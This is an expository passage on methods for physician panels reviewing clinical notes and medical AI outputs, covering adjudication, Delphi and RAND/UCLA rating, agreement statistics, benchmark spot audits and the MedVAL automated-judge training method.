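Readers often miss a subtle fracture but accept it once a colleague points it out, so accepting a finding if any one reader reported it worked as well as discussion. A wrong dose in a note is similarly easy to miss but easy to recognize once pointed out. Opacities are usually easy to see but hard to classify, and accepting any one reader's finding removed the whole benefit of using a panel. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs, because radiologists disagreed about how much was abnormal. Duggan and colleagues measured only agreement between panels, since they had no scans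 or outcomes to show which panel was right.

### Adjudication, discussion, Delphi and RAND/UCLA

In double review with adjudication, two reviewers judge each note without seeing each other's verdict. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if not, a third reviewer decides. For a yes-or-no question, a third reviewer who is no better than the others and doesn't know their verdicts gives the same result as a majority vote of three. Two reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time disagree on 32 percent of notes, so the procedure takes 2.32 readings per note on average instead of three.

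Adjudication removes many individual mistakes, but the adjudicator never sees those that both reviewers make. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of notes, so even a perfect adjudicator could raise accuracy only to 96 percent. If 10 percent of notes mislead everyone, both are wrong on 11 percent. The adjudicator also decides nearly a third of the notes alone, so one senior doctor's habits can shape the whole result, though rotating the role reduces that influence.

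A majority vote gives nobody this power. It removes the errors of one careless or unusually strict reviewer, but it also overrules a reviewer who is the only one to notice something. If there are more than two possible verdicts, three reviewers may each choose a different one, leaving no majority.

Discussion to consensus should also begin with private verdicts, or the first speaker may influence the others. The reviewers then explain their reasons, reread the disputed notes and revise their verdicts until they agree or reach a set limit. In Duggan and colleagues' study, 88 percent of disagreements ended within two rounds. But a panel can agree on a wrong answer. The two panels in that study reached opposite conclusions after discussing the same possible collapsed lung, and for nodules the panels agreed with each other slightly less after discussion than before.

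Reviewers may also defer to a senior or forceful colleague. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem among sleep technologists who met to agree on how to classify stretches of overnight recordings. The group favoured its most dominant members and those who seemed most expert, and a video call had similar problems. The main study used written comments under pseudonyms instead.

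The Delphi method goes further and has no meeting. RAND, a US research institute, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. Experts whose answers are far from the group's may have to explain why. After several rounds, the answers often converge.

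Anonymity in a Delphi panel reduces deference to rank, but an expert who sees that everyone else chose 3 may move from 7 to 4 just to avoid justifying an unusual answer. The apparent consensus is then partly a product of the procedure. The facilitator can also distort the result by leaving out a comment that seemed irrelevant. Several rounds take weeks, so Delphi is better suited to writing a clinic's definition of a serious error than to judging its monthly sample of notes.

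In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted the method for medicine. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, includes a sample form on which doctors rate two heart procedures from 1 to 9 for patients with different patterns of blocked arteries. The doctors first read a summary of the research and rate every case alone. They then meet, discuss the cases on which they differed and rate all the cases again privately, without having to agree. A median rating of 7 to 9 means the treatment is appropriate, and 1 to 3 means it is inappropriate, unless the panel is too divided.

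A panel of eight to ten is usually considered divided when at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. Suppose nine clinicians rate how serious it is to leave a patient's tiredness out of a note. Ratings of 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 have a median of 5, and so do ratings of 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 9. The first set shows agreement that the omission is moderately serious, while the second shows disagreement about whether it matters at all. Reporting only the median would hide this difference. Because the doctors still meet, a persuasive colleague can influence them, although the private second rating makes that influence easier to resist.

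### Hidden names, calibration sessions and rating guides

Blinding can hide from a reviewer the other reviewers' verdicts, their names, or whether a person or a model wrote the note. Hiding names does not prevent pressure to agree with the majority. Schaekermann and colleagues' software showed how many panel members had chosen each answer, so a member who disagreed with all the others could see this. Showing only the reasons, not the votes, in the first round of discussion would reduce that pressure. Some early testers revised their answers without reading the others' comments, so the researchers made the comments open automatically.

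Some evaluations of model-written text follow only part of this procedure. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* assessed chatbot advice about a childhood disease of the blood vessels. Two clinically trained graduate students practised with the scoring rules, then scored every answer independently, and a senior physician settled their disagreements. But the students knew which chatbot had written each answer, so both may have favoured the same one. Settling their disagreements wouldn't correct a preference they shared.

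In a calibration session, reviewers score the same examples and compare their reasons, either before grading begins or while it is under way. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* describes two trainee retina specialists who settled their differences with a senior colleague every week. After eight meetings, their kappa for grading colour photographs was about 0.9, but their measurements of the area of retina without blood flow still agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation 0.49). Calibration removes disagreements caused by differing definitions, but it can also teach everyone the senior colleague's mistakes, and agreement will rise either way. Having reviewers score a few clinical notes with known errors would show whether their accuracy has improved too.

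Records of past adjudications make good teaching material. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), researchers showed ten non-specialist eye care workers which difficult cases they had graded wrongly. Those who also saw the experts' discussions of these cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only their mistakes.

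A written rating guide provides some of the benefit of a meeting. In the study by Ali and colleagues, two remote panels used a guide that broke the grade down into individual features of the eye, and they reached consensus in fewer rounds than the two that assigned only an overall grade. For notes, reviewers could use a guide to check separately whether each drug, dose, allergy and follow-up appointment matches the recording, instead of rating the accuracy of the note as a whole.

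### Panels that rate model-written text

Recent studies of model-written text suggest that narrow questions with a clear source produce much better agreement than overall impressions:

- Two reviewers rated the quality of model-written reports on rehabilitation patients in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*. Their weighted kappa was 0.35, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.53.
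- In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated model-written summaries of hospital stays. Reliability was mostly moderate, and the lower confidence limits for overall quality, completeness, conciseness and readability were between 0.25 and 0.34.
- Reviewers in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* decided whether a model's warnings about prescriptions were hallucinations, such as a drug interaction that the package insert did not mention. Their kappa was 0.81 in one test and 0.86 in another.

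The studies differ in other ways, and kappa also depends on how common errors are. Still, a clinic that wants reviewers to agree should first try asking them a narrower question, which costs less than adding reviewers.

Whole panels can also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second expert panel rescored 30 cases in which a first panel had judged the models' diagnoses. The weighted kappa between the panels was 0.41 for the main diagnosis, 0.32 for safety and only 0.15 for the list of alternative diagnoses. The retinal panels had kappas above 0.9, but they graded photographs on an established scale with a long tradition of training. A clinic can't assume that three doctors will judge model-written text as consistently.

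The largest of these studies used short answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected ten physicians' ratings of five models' answers to medical exam questions. The physicians saw a reference answer and marked each model's answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They never discussed the answers or calibrated their ratings.

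All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed 84 percent of the time on average, and a single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine 88 percent of the time. If every answer had been equally hard to judge and errors had been independent, 84 percent agreement between pairs would imply about 91 percent agreement with the majority. The observed 88 percent is lower, which suggests that disagreement was concentrated in a subset of contested answers. A clinic can therefore reserve extra reviewers for contested notes.

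For the other 3,600 questions, each answer had two reviewers, and a tenth physician rated the answers again if the reviewers' verdicts left any of them without a majority. Of 18,000 answers, 2,770 (15 percent) needed this extra rating, which settled 2,537 of them. At the end, 353 answers had no consensus. But a third vote always breaks a tie between two yes-or-no verdicts if nobody abstains, so settling most of the answers doesn't show that the resulting verdicts were right.

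### Estimating reviewers' reliability without known answers

A majority vote gives the best and the worst reviewer equal weight. If nobody knows which notes are truly bad, it may seem impossible to give the better reviewer more weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a solution, originally for working out patients' true responses from conflicting records. It uses the pattern of agreement among reviewers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applied the method to people's ratings of emotions in videos, describes the steps. For notes, they are:

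1. Give each note a provisional verdict, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional verdicts as true and calculate each reviewer's error rates from them.
3. Recalculate each note's verdict, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results hardly change.

The full model uses probabilities instead of firm verdicts. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) gives each rater a sensitivity and a specificity, which also suits a good-or-bad verdict on a note. If *p* is the share of notes that are bad, then

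odds that a note is bad = p / (1 − p) × one factor for each reviewer

where a reviewer who flags the note contributes sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and one who passes it contributes (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose the model estimates that 5 percent of notes are bad, that Anna has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, and that Ben and Carla each have a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. If only Anna flags a note, the odds that it is bad are 0.0526 × 80 × 0.632 × 0.632, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63 percent. If Ben and Carla flag it and Anna passes it, the probability is 40 percent. A majority vote would pass the note in the first case and flag it in the second, which is the less probable verdict both times.

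The model needs at least three reviewers. Three people who each flag or pass a note can produce eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers. This matches the seven unknowns, which are the share of bad notes and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Two reviewers give only three numbers for five unknowns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when there are three or more raters of uneven reliability and their kappa is below 0.6. If reviewers are similar and mostly agree, a majority vote gives nearly the same result.

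According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that raters' answers are independent given the true label. This assumption often fails with clinical notes. Suppose Ben and Carla read only the finished note, while Anna also listens to the recording. Ben and Carla will pass the same notes with omissions, and only Anna will flag them. The model could treat her flags as false alarms and give less weight to the only reviewer who can find omissions.

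A monthly sample is also small for this purpose. If 5 of 100 notes are bad, each reviewer's estimated sensitivity depends on about five notes. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes a hierarchical version in which reviewers' error rates come from a common distribution, so chance results on a few notes change one reviewer's estimate less. It also warns that more elaborate models are hard to fit to the small datasets common in medicine. A clinic would do better to combine several months of ratings, or to measure sensitivity directly with planted errors.

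### Three hundred readings

Suppose a clinic can afford 300 readings. It could read 300 notes once or 100 notes three times. For estimating an error rate, 300 notes are better. If each note gets *m* readings and the clinic has *T* readings in total, the variance of the average rating is

variance = (m × variation between notes + variation between readings of the same note) / T

Increasing *m* always increases the variance, because repeated readings reduce only the noise in reading and leave fewer notes in the sample.

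The table assumes that 5 percent of notes are bad, that each reviewer independently notices 60 percent of them, and that someone checks every flag against the recording. When a note is read three times, one confirmed flag is enough to count it as bad. The table also assumes that the clinic knows the reviewers' sensitivity and corrects its estimate for missed errors.

| | 300 notes read once | 100 notes read three times |
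| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad notes in the sample, on average | 15 | 5 |
| Bad notes found, on average | 9 | 4.7 |
| Standard error of the estimated rate | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Upper bound if reviewers find none | 1.7% | 3.2% |

Reviewers also find and correct almost twice as many bad notes when they read more notes once each instead of reading fewer notes repeatedly. Extra readings could be worthwhile if obtaining each recording cost much more than reviewing it, but the reviewer's time is usually most of the cost.

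The clinic should still divide the 300 notes among several reviewers at random. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments from HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions. The physicians' general strictness or leniency explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments, but that means their average pass rates had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If one physician read all 300 notes, an error of that size would remain however many notes the clinic added. Dividing the notes among three physicians would reduce it to about 3.8 points, and among ten to about 2.1. The figures would be different for rare errors in notes, but the same reasoning applies.

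When the verdict on a single note matters, several readings are better than one. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, reading 300 notes once gives about 60 wrong verdicts. Reading 100 notes three times gives about 10. If the third reviewer is called in only when the first two disagree, the same 300 readings would cover about 129 notes with the same accuracy. A clinic might need several readings before it reports a vendor to a regulator or decides that an error harmed a patient.

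The clinic can also combine the two approaches. It could read 240 notes once and expect about 12 flags, some of them false. Two more reviewers could then read each flagged note, which would take 24 readings. The remaining 36 readings could go to a random selection of notes that the first reviewer passed, because rereading only the flagged notes could lower the estimated error rate but never raise it. Over a year, the 432 rereadings of passed notes would include about nine with errors that the first reviewer had missed.

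### Disagreement that a clinic should report

Voting cannot fix every cause of disagreement between experts. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about patients with a bone marrow cancer. Two experts agreed directly on 65 percent of the answers, and adjudication settled another 29 percent. Of the adjudicated answers, 39 percent were interchangeable, 36 percent differed in clinically unimportant ways, and only 8 percent, about 12 answers, involved a clinically significant disagreement. The study excluded the remaining 31 questions because the experts or the adjudicator abstained, which was more honest than forcing an answer.

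Missing information is another common cause of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.2 percent of cases with no such uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference, with disagreement on 13.4 percent of cases. Perhaps physicians could agree that the evidence was unsettled and judge whether the answer reflected that. These categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of its causes remain unknown. One is probably that the same person judges inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies they had called atypical repeated that diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

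Before a clinic records a case as uncertain, it should find out why the reviewers disagree. If one of them overlooked a sentence in the recording, the others can show where it is. If a physician wants a kidney test before approving a prescription renewal, someone should obtain the result. If reviewers apply different definitions of a serious error, the clinic needs a better guide.

Some disagreements will remain even after discussion. In Schaekermann and colleagues' main study, panels of three sleep technologists disagreed on 44 percent of 10,349 half-minute stretches of recording. After three rounds of written discussion, in which they tied their reasons to the official rules, 37 percent of those disagreements were still unresolved. More rounds might have produced agreement, but perhaps only because the technologists got tired of arguing.

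Cases on which reviewers remain divided should appear separately in the results. If reviewers of 100 notes agree that three contain a serious error but remain divided over another four, the clinic can report an error rate of 3 to 7 percent, plus the usual sampling uncertainty. A majority vote might give 5 percent and hide that a slightly stricter panel would have reported 7. Disagreement is also useful when deciding about one patient. If two physicians would renew a blood thinner and one would first ask about recent bleeding, it makes sense to ask the patient before renewing it.

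## Physician consensus and spot audits in medical AI benchmarks

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. Companies and universities that build benchmarks must also decide how many items experts should check and what to do when the experts disagree. They often publish more about these checks than hospitals do, including counts that let readers work out how much a check could have missed.

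### HealthBench and its consensus criteria

In 2025, Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that each end with a message a model has to answer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own Chinese benchmark in *ClinConsensus*, and report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging HealthBench answers, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer should do, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and negative points if it describes something harmful. The model's score depends on the total.

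Many of these criteria reflect one physician's view of one conversation. OpenAI therefore also developed 34 consensus criteria for especially important behaviour, and applied each to a conversation only if several physicians agreed it was relevant. Physicians who agree that a criterion is relevant can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that such disagreements were about twice as common when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded.

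OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades the answers. To compare its verdicts with physicians', OpenAI used the macro-F1 score. For any one verdict, such as "met",

F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave it) / (times the first gave it + times the second gave it)

The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict, because its F1 for the other verdict would be zero. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 against the physicians and did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. It was therefore about as good as a typical physician at predicting other physicians' verdicts, but that level of agreement still allows for many errors.

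Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models. Two separate groups of physicians, 135 people in all, judged whether answers met criteria in the same 82,500 cases. The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77, and GPT-5.1's average against the two groups was 0.76. But GPT-5.1 marked only 37 percent of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51 and 54 percent. A grader can therefore agree with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other and still produce a very different overall rate of criteria met.

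Zheng and colleagues object to adding up points because several minor merits can make up for a missing safety step. Their benchmark has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. On average, models met 60 percent of the general criteria, such as clear communication, but only 39 percent of those about the medical content of the case. In one case, a patient on cancer immunotherapy may have developed lung inflammation as a side effect. Every model left out the specialist tests and treatment steps, but their answers still met 27.6 percent of the criteria on average.

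The threshold of ten came from answers that physicians wrote for 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians found that these answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Since even physicians left most criteria unmet, an unmet criterion is a poor definition of an error. The criteria also all count equally, so a missing drug warning lowers the score only as much as a missing courtesy. A clinic adapting such a list to check notes would first have to pick out the few items whose absence could harm a patient.

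### Spot audits of 100 questions and 81 sessions

Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) audited *ObGynLongBench*, their benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions based on the records of 976 pregnancies, much as a clinic might audit its notes. Language models extracted decision rules from textbooks and guidelines and helped turn them into questions with a designated correct answer. Three resident physicians who had not helped build the benchmark then each checked the same 100 randomly chosen questions against the patient's full record up to the point of the question.

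By majority vote, the residents judged 96 of the designated answers correct, 1 incorrect and 2 uncertain. They split three ways on one other question, which Xiang and colleagues also counted as uncertain, for a total of 3. Two of the questions were ambiguous.

In a second benchmark, a model acts as a physician's assistant, looking up records and questioning a simulated patient. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, had one physician with 15 years' experience read a quarter of the sessions. She judged 95 percent of those plausible. If the researchers sampled from all 324 sessions, she read 81 and rejected about four.

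| Problem found | Number in sample | 95 percent interval | Equivalent in whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect answer (Xiang and colleagues) | 1 of 100 | 0.2–5.4% | 3–82 of 1,500 |
| Incorrect or uncertain answer (Xiang and colleagues) | 4 of 100 | 1.6–9.8% | 24–148 of 1,500 |
| Ambiguous question (Xiang and colleagues) | 2 of 100 | 0.6–7.0% | 8–105 of 1,500 |
| Implausible session (Du and colleagues) | 4 of 81 | 1.9–12.0% | 6–39 of 324 |

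The intervals use Wilson's formula, like those for the Davis pilot. The physician read a quarter of all sessions, and correcting for this would narrow the last interval to roughly 2 to 11 percent.

Xiang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5 percent of the answers in the whole benchmark are clearly incorrect. The one-sided upper bound of 4.7 percent supports this, but the two-sided interval extends to 5.4 percent, or about 80 wrong answers. This difference hardly matters in practice. It matters more whether the three uncertain answers are wrong, since counting them as wrong nearly doubles the upper limit.

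The residents may also have missed wrong answers. They saw the designated answer before judging it, which could have swayed them, as the AI's suggestions swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The records were also long, averaging about 31,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Having the residents answer each question before seeing the designated answer would have been a stricter test.

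The majority vote also overruled some "incorrect" verdicts. The residents gave five in total, and at most three concerned the one answer that the majority rejected. The other two or three must have been on separate questions, where only one resident thought the answer was wrong. With a traceable rule and a full record for each question, these answers would have been worth rechecking.

How builders respond to an error matters as much as the sample size. Du and colleagues used the physician's comments to improve the instructions for generating sessions, but at that stage regenerated only the sessions she had rejected. If the remaining 243 sessions had the same error rate, about 12 were also implausible. The physician and eight trained annotators later rated all 324 sessions for realism, and none scored below 3.5 out of 5. The annotators, who had backgrounds in AI research, also checked every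 field of the data and found that 8 percent of the grading criteria needed revision. Checking only a quarter of the data would have left about three-quarters of those criteria unrevised.

Zheng and colleagues had senior clinicians audit about 20 percent of their cases at random, and revised or removed any that failed. For a benchmark of 2,500 cases, that is about 500. If 25 of those had failed, the estimated failure rate would be 5 percent, with an interval of 3.4 to 7.3 percent, and about 100 faulty cases would remain among the other 2,000 unless the builders responded by checking more.

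The random audit was the last of several checks. A physician other than the author had already reviewed every case. For the largest group, about 1,800 cases, the senior reviewers also closely examined 10 to 30 percent of each author's work, depending on its quality. A clinic could likewise check a larger share of notes from physicians whose signed notes often contain errors. To estimate the overall error rate, it would then have to weight the results to account for each note's chance of selection, as in any stratified sample.

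### Why reviewers who nearly always agree can have a kappa of zero

The residents in the obstetrics audit also rated whether each question was clear. One of them rated all 100 questions clear, and another rated 97 clear. They agreed on 97 percent of the questions, yet their kappa is exactly zero. If one reviewer passes everything, the agreement expected by chance is the same as the other reviewer's pass rate:

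κ = (0.97 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = 0

If one reviewer at a clinic passes all 100 notes in a sample and a colleague flags ten, they agree on 90 percent of the notes, but their kappa is zero. Neither figure shows whether the first reviewer missed ten errors or the second raised ten false alarms, so someone has to check the ten flagged notes against the recordings.

Because nearly all the ratings fell into one category, Xiang and colleagues reported a different measure, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a verdict with two options, this is

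chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that the two reviewers flag. In the clinic example, π is 5 percent, so chance agreement is 9.5 percent and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. The same 100 pairs of verdicts therefore give a kappa of zero and an AC1 that most readers would consider excellent.

The three residents had an AC1 of 0.927 on whether the designated answers were correct. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more reviewers, is only about 0.22 when calculated from their published counts. Pairs of residents agreed 93 percent of the time on average, but given how often they gave each rating overall, they would have agreed 91 percent of the time by chance.

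AC1 is high here because the residents nearly always agreed that a good answer was good. Kappa is low because they seldom doubted the same answers, though it is also very imprecise because they doubted so few. A clinic looking for rare errors should worry more about the low kappa. AC1 can be high even when a reviewer has stopped reading, as the example of the reviewer who passed everything shows.

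It is more informative to publish how many items both reviewers flagged and how many only one flagged. Readers can calculate the F1 score for the rare verdict from these counts. In the clinic example, the score is zero because the reviewers flagged none of the same notes. If each reviewer had flagged ten notes and eight were the same, it would be 0.8.

### Reviewing every item and keeping only those that pass

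Some benchmark builders had physicians review every question. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned recent published case reports into sets of questions that follow a patient from first assessment to long-term care. One AI model wrote the questions and another criticised them, then a further AI check reduced the 2,092 sets to 1,869. In the first phase of human review, physicians checked that each question matched the case report and could be answered from the information given. Senior physicians then reviewed their assessments. Reviewers were told throughout to reject any question that might be flawed.

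The two phases involved 239 physicians and left 1,822 sets, from which the builders chose 1,407 for balance across diseases. The senior physicians disagreed with the first reviewers in 8.7 percent of cases, and they settled every disagreement within two rounds of revision. Wang and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but the senior physicians were reviewing their colleagues' assessments, so their opinions were not independent. Reviewers who judged the questions separately might have disagreed more often.

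Thorough checking of medical text is slow even when reviewers have the source and a written standard. The review took 1,772 hours and cost about $42,300, or about 57 minutes and $23 for each of the 1,869 sets of three to six questions. Zheng and colleagues estimate that independent review of one of their cases, with its 30 criteria, took two to four hours.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *GPAgentBench-2K* from real records of visits to general practitioners. Two senior physicians assessed whether each record contained enough evidence for the diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis and treatment were right. For patients the GP had referred, they assessed whether the referral was necessary and went to the right specialty. Chen and colleagues kept only the 2,428 cases that met all the criteria for their type.

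The strictest such rule keeps an item only if every reviewer approves it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items are flawed, and each reviewer independently rejects 60 percent of the flawed items and 5 percent of the good ones.

| | One reviewer must approve | Two must both approve | Three must all approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed items kept | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Good items kept | 903 | 857 | 815 |
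| Flawed share of what remains | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Good items lost | 48 | 93 | 135 |

The second reviewer removes 12 more flawed items but also about 45 more good ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a benchmark, because it has plenty of candidate questions and loses little by discarding a good one. The benefit shrinks if the reviewers overlook the same flaws. If all reviewers miss the same 20 flawed items, the second and third reviewers remove only good ones.

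### How fast 160 physicians would have had to read

The largest of these reviews covered training data for a medical model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeMed-R1* that over two months, 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 candidate questions, each with a worked explanation. They kept 311,088, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians.

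If at least two clinicians read each retained item and at least one read each of the 51,042 others, the minimum number of readings is

2 × 311,088 + 51,042 = 673,218

This is about 4,200 readings per physician, or about 98 a day, assuming 43 working days in two months. A physician who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had just under five minutes for each reading, and one who fitted the work into two hours a day alongside a clinical job would have had 74 seconds. In that time, the physician had to read the question and the explanation, and in the second pass also score the explanation on five scales and correct it if necessary.

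Seventy-four seconds is probably too short to check a chain of medical reasoning carefully, though five minutes may be enough for an exam question. Ding and colleagues report that the physicians were paid, which makes it more likely that they worked long hours. Ninety percent were residents, and nearly half were in their first or second year.

The scores don't show how carefully the reviewers read the explanations. On four of the five scales, reviewers gave more than 92 percent of the explanations the same score. For example, 94.2 percent got the middle score for the structure of their reasoning, and 96.4 percent got the top score for clinical value. The explanations may have been that uniform, or tired reviewers may have fallen into the habit of giving the same score. Mixing in a few hundred explanations with known errors would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

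Other figures in the account are hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues write that 81 percent of the retained items needed no edits, 16 percent were revised and 3 percent were removed, but removed items can't be among those retained. The total also fell from 362,130 to 311,088, a loss of 14 percent rather than 3 percent. A clinic or regulator relying on such a review would need the number of items at each stage and the reason for each removal. Outsiders likewise need a count at each stage of Utah's pilot.

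The project also used focused review. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, attempted each question up to five times. At least two licensed clinicians then examined the 6.4 percent of questions it failed every time. Repeated failure by a capable model is an easily obtained sign that the designated answer may be wrong. However, this method misses wrong designated answers that DeepSeek-R1 also gives, so the physicians still had to read the questions where its answer matched.

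### Deleting a test question and correcting a patient's record

A few errors in a benchmark's answer key do little damage. If 1 percent of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 99 percent. The models that Xiang and colleagues tested scored between 41 and 69 percent when given the full patient history, so a 1 percent error rate in the key could change the order of two closely matched models but not the conclusion that all of them make many mistakes. Knowing that the key's error rate is below 5 percent is enough to support that conclusion. At a clinic that produces 2,000 notes a month, the same limit would allow nearly 100 notes with serious errors each month.

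When benchmark builders discover a flawed question, they can delete it and recalculate every model's score. A clinic that finds a wrong dose in last month's notes has to correct the record, find out whether the pharmacy dispensed the drug, and contact the patient, who may already have taken it for weeks. Rejecting good items also creates more work for a clinic than for benchmark builders. The visit still needs a note and the patient still needs a prescription, so a physician has to do the work the model was supposed to save.

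A clinic can use the strict rule only for outputs it can hold back. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, for instance, a renewal for a blood thinner could go out only if two physicians independently approved it. Every other case would go to a doctor who contacts the patient. Some patients would wait longer for a prescription that was fine, but that may be worthwhile for a drug with serious risks, as long as the patient doesn't run out of tablets.

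Deleting items also changes what a benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues dropped visits whose records lacked enough evidence to confirm the diagnosis, but a GP sees such patients every day. Zheng and colleagues excluded cases on which existing models scored above 50 percent, which made their test harder than ordinary work. Neither benchmark's scores can therefore be used as the error rate at a particular clinic. For the same reason, a clinic estimating its own error rate should keep incomplete and disputed notes in the sample.

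A benchmark also stays the same until its builders revise it, so one thorough review remains useful for as long as people use that version. Wang and colleagues plan to update theirs twice a year and will have to check the new cases each time. But a clinic's scribe produces new notes every day. If each note took the 57 minutes the physicians spent on a set of questions, reviewing 2,000 notes a month would take about 1,900 hours, the full-time work of roughly 12 physicians. A visit note is usually quicker to check than several linked exam questions, but even at ten minutes a note, the clinic would need two physicians reviewing full time.

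## Automated judges checked against physicians: MedVAL and later audits

An automated judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It could read every note that a clinic's physicians have no time to recheck, so some researchers want a judge to grade every output and experts to check the judge. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* that expert review is too slow and expensive for continuous monitoring. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare, predicts that these judges will let clinicians review summaries more selectively.

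Automated judges could save a lot of physicians' time. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested a judge that graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds for about 5 cents. Physicians took about ten minutes. At those rates, grading 2,000 outputs would cost about $100 with the judge, or take physicians 333 hours. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on which errors the judge misses, and physicians have to grade some of the same outputs to find out.

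### How MedVAL trains a judge on corrupted text

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, describe MedVAL, a method for training judges without any grades from physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4o acts as both the generator, which writes the training examples, and the validator, which grades them:

1. The generator writes a normal output from a source text, such as a summary of a radiology report.
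2. It writes a second version with errors of a randomly chosen severity: none (0), low risk (0.33), moderate risk (0.67) or high risk (1).
3. The validator compares both versions with the source and grades how far each departs from it.
4. A filter discards examples in which the validator's grades don't fit the severity requested from the generator.
5. The future judge trains on the remaining examples and learns to reproduce the validator's grades.

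If *c* is the validator's grade for the normal version, *k* its grade for the corrupted version and *δ* the requested severity, then

consistency = 1 − [c² + (k − δ)² + (k − c − δ)²] / 6

The filter keeps examples that score at least 0.9, which left 1,131 of 2,000. If the generator inserts a high-risk error and the validator detects no error, the example scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, and is removed. But if the validator grades a moderate-risk error as low risk, the example scores 0.96 and is kept. MedVAL treats low-risk outputs as acceptable and moderate-risk ones as potentially unsafe, so the filter can keep examples in which a potentially unsafe output is graded as acceptable.

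### Missed errors behind an F1 of 83 percent

To test the judges, Aali and colleagues collected 840 model outputs from six tasks: answering medication questions, summarising patients' queries, summarising radiology findings, rewriting radiology conclusions in plain language, translating hospital summaries into Spanish, and turning doctor-patient conversations into an assessment and plan. They again asked the generator for errors of random severity. Twelve physicians graded the outputs without knowing which errors had been requested. Outputs graded as moderate or high risk counted as unsafe.

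Training raised the average F1 score for unsafe outputs from 66.2 to 82.8 percent across five judges:

| Judge | F1 before training | F1 after training | Unsafe outputs missed after training | Safe outputs flagged after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.3% | 80.9% | 8% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 80.4% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 82.3% | 16% | 25% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80.9% | 85.5% | 15% | 17% |
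| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 84.9% | 21% | 9% |

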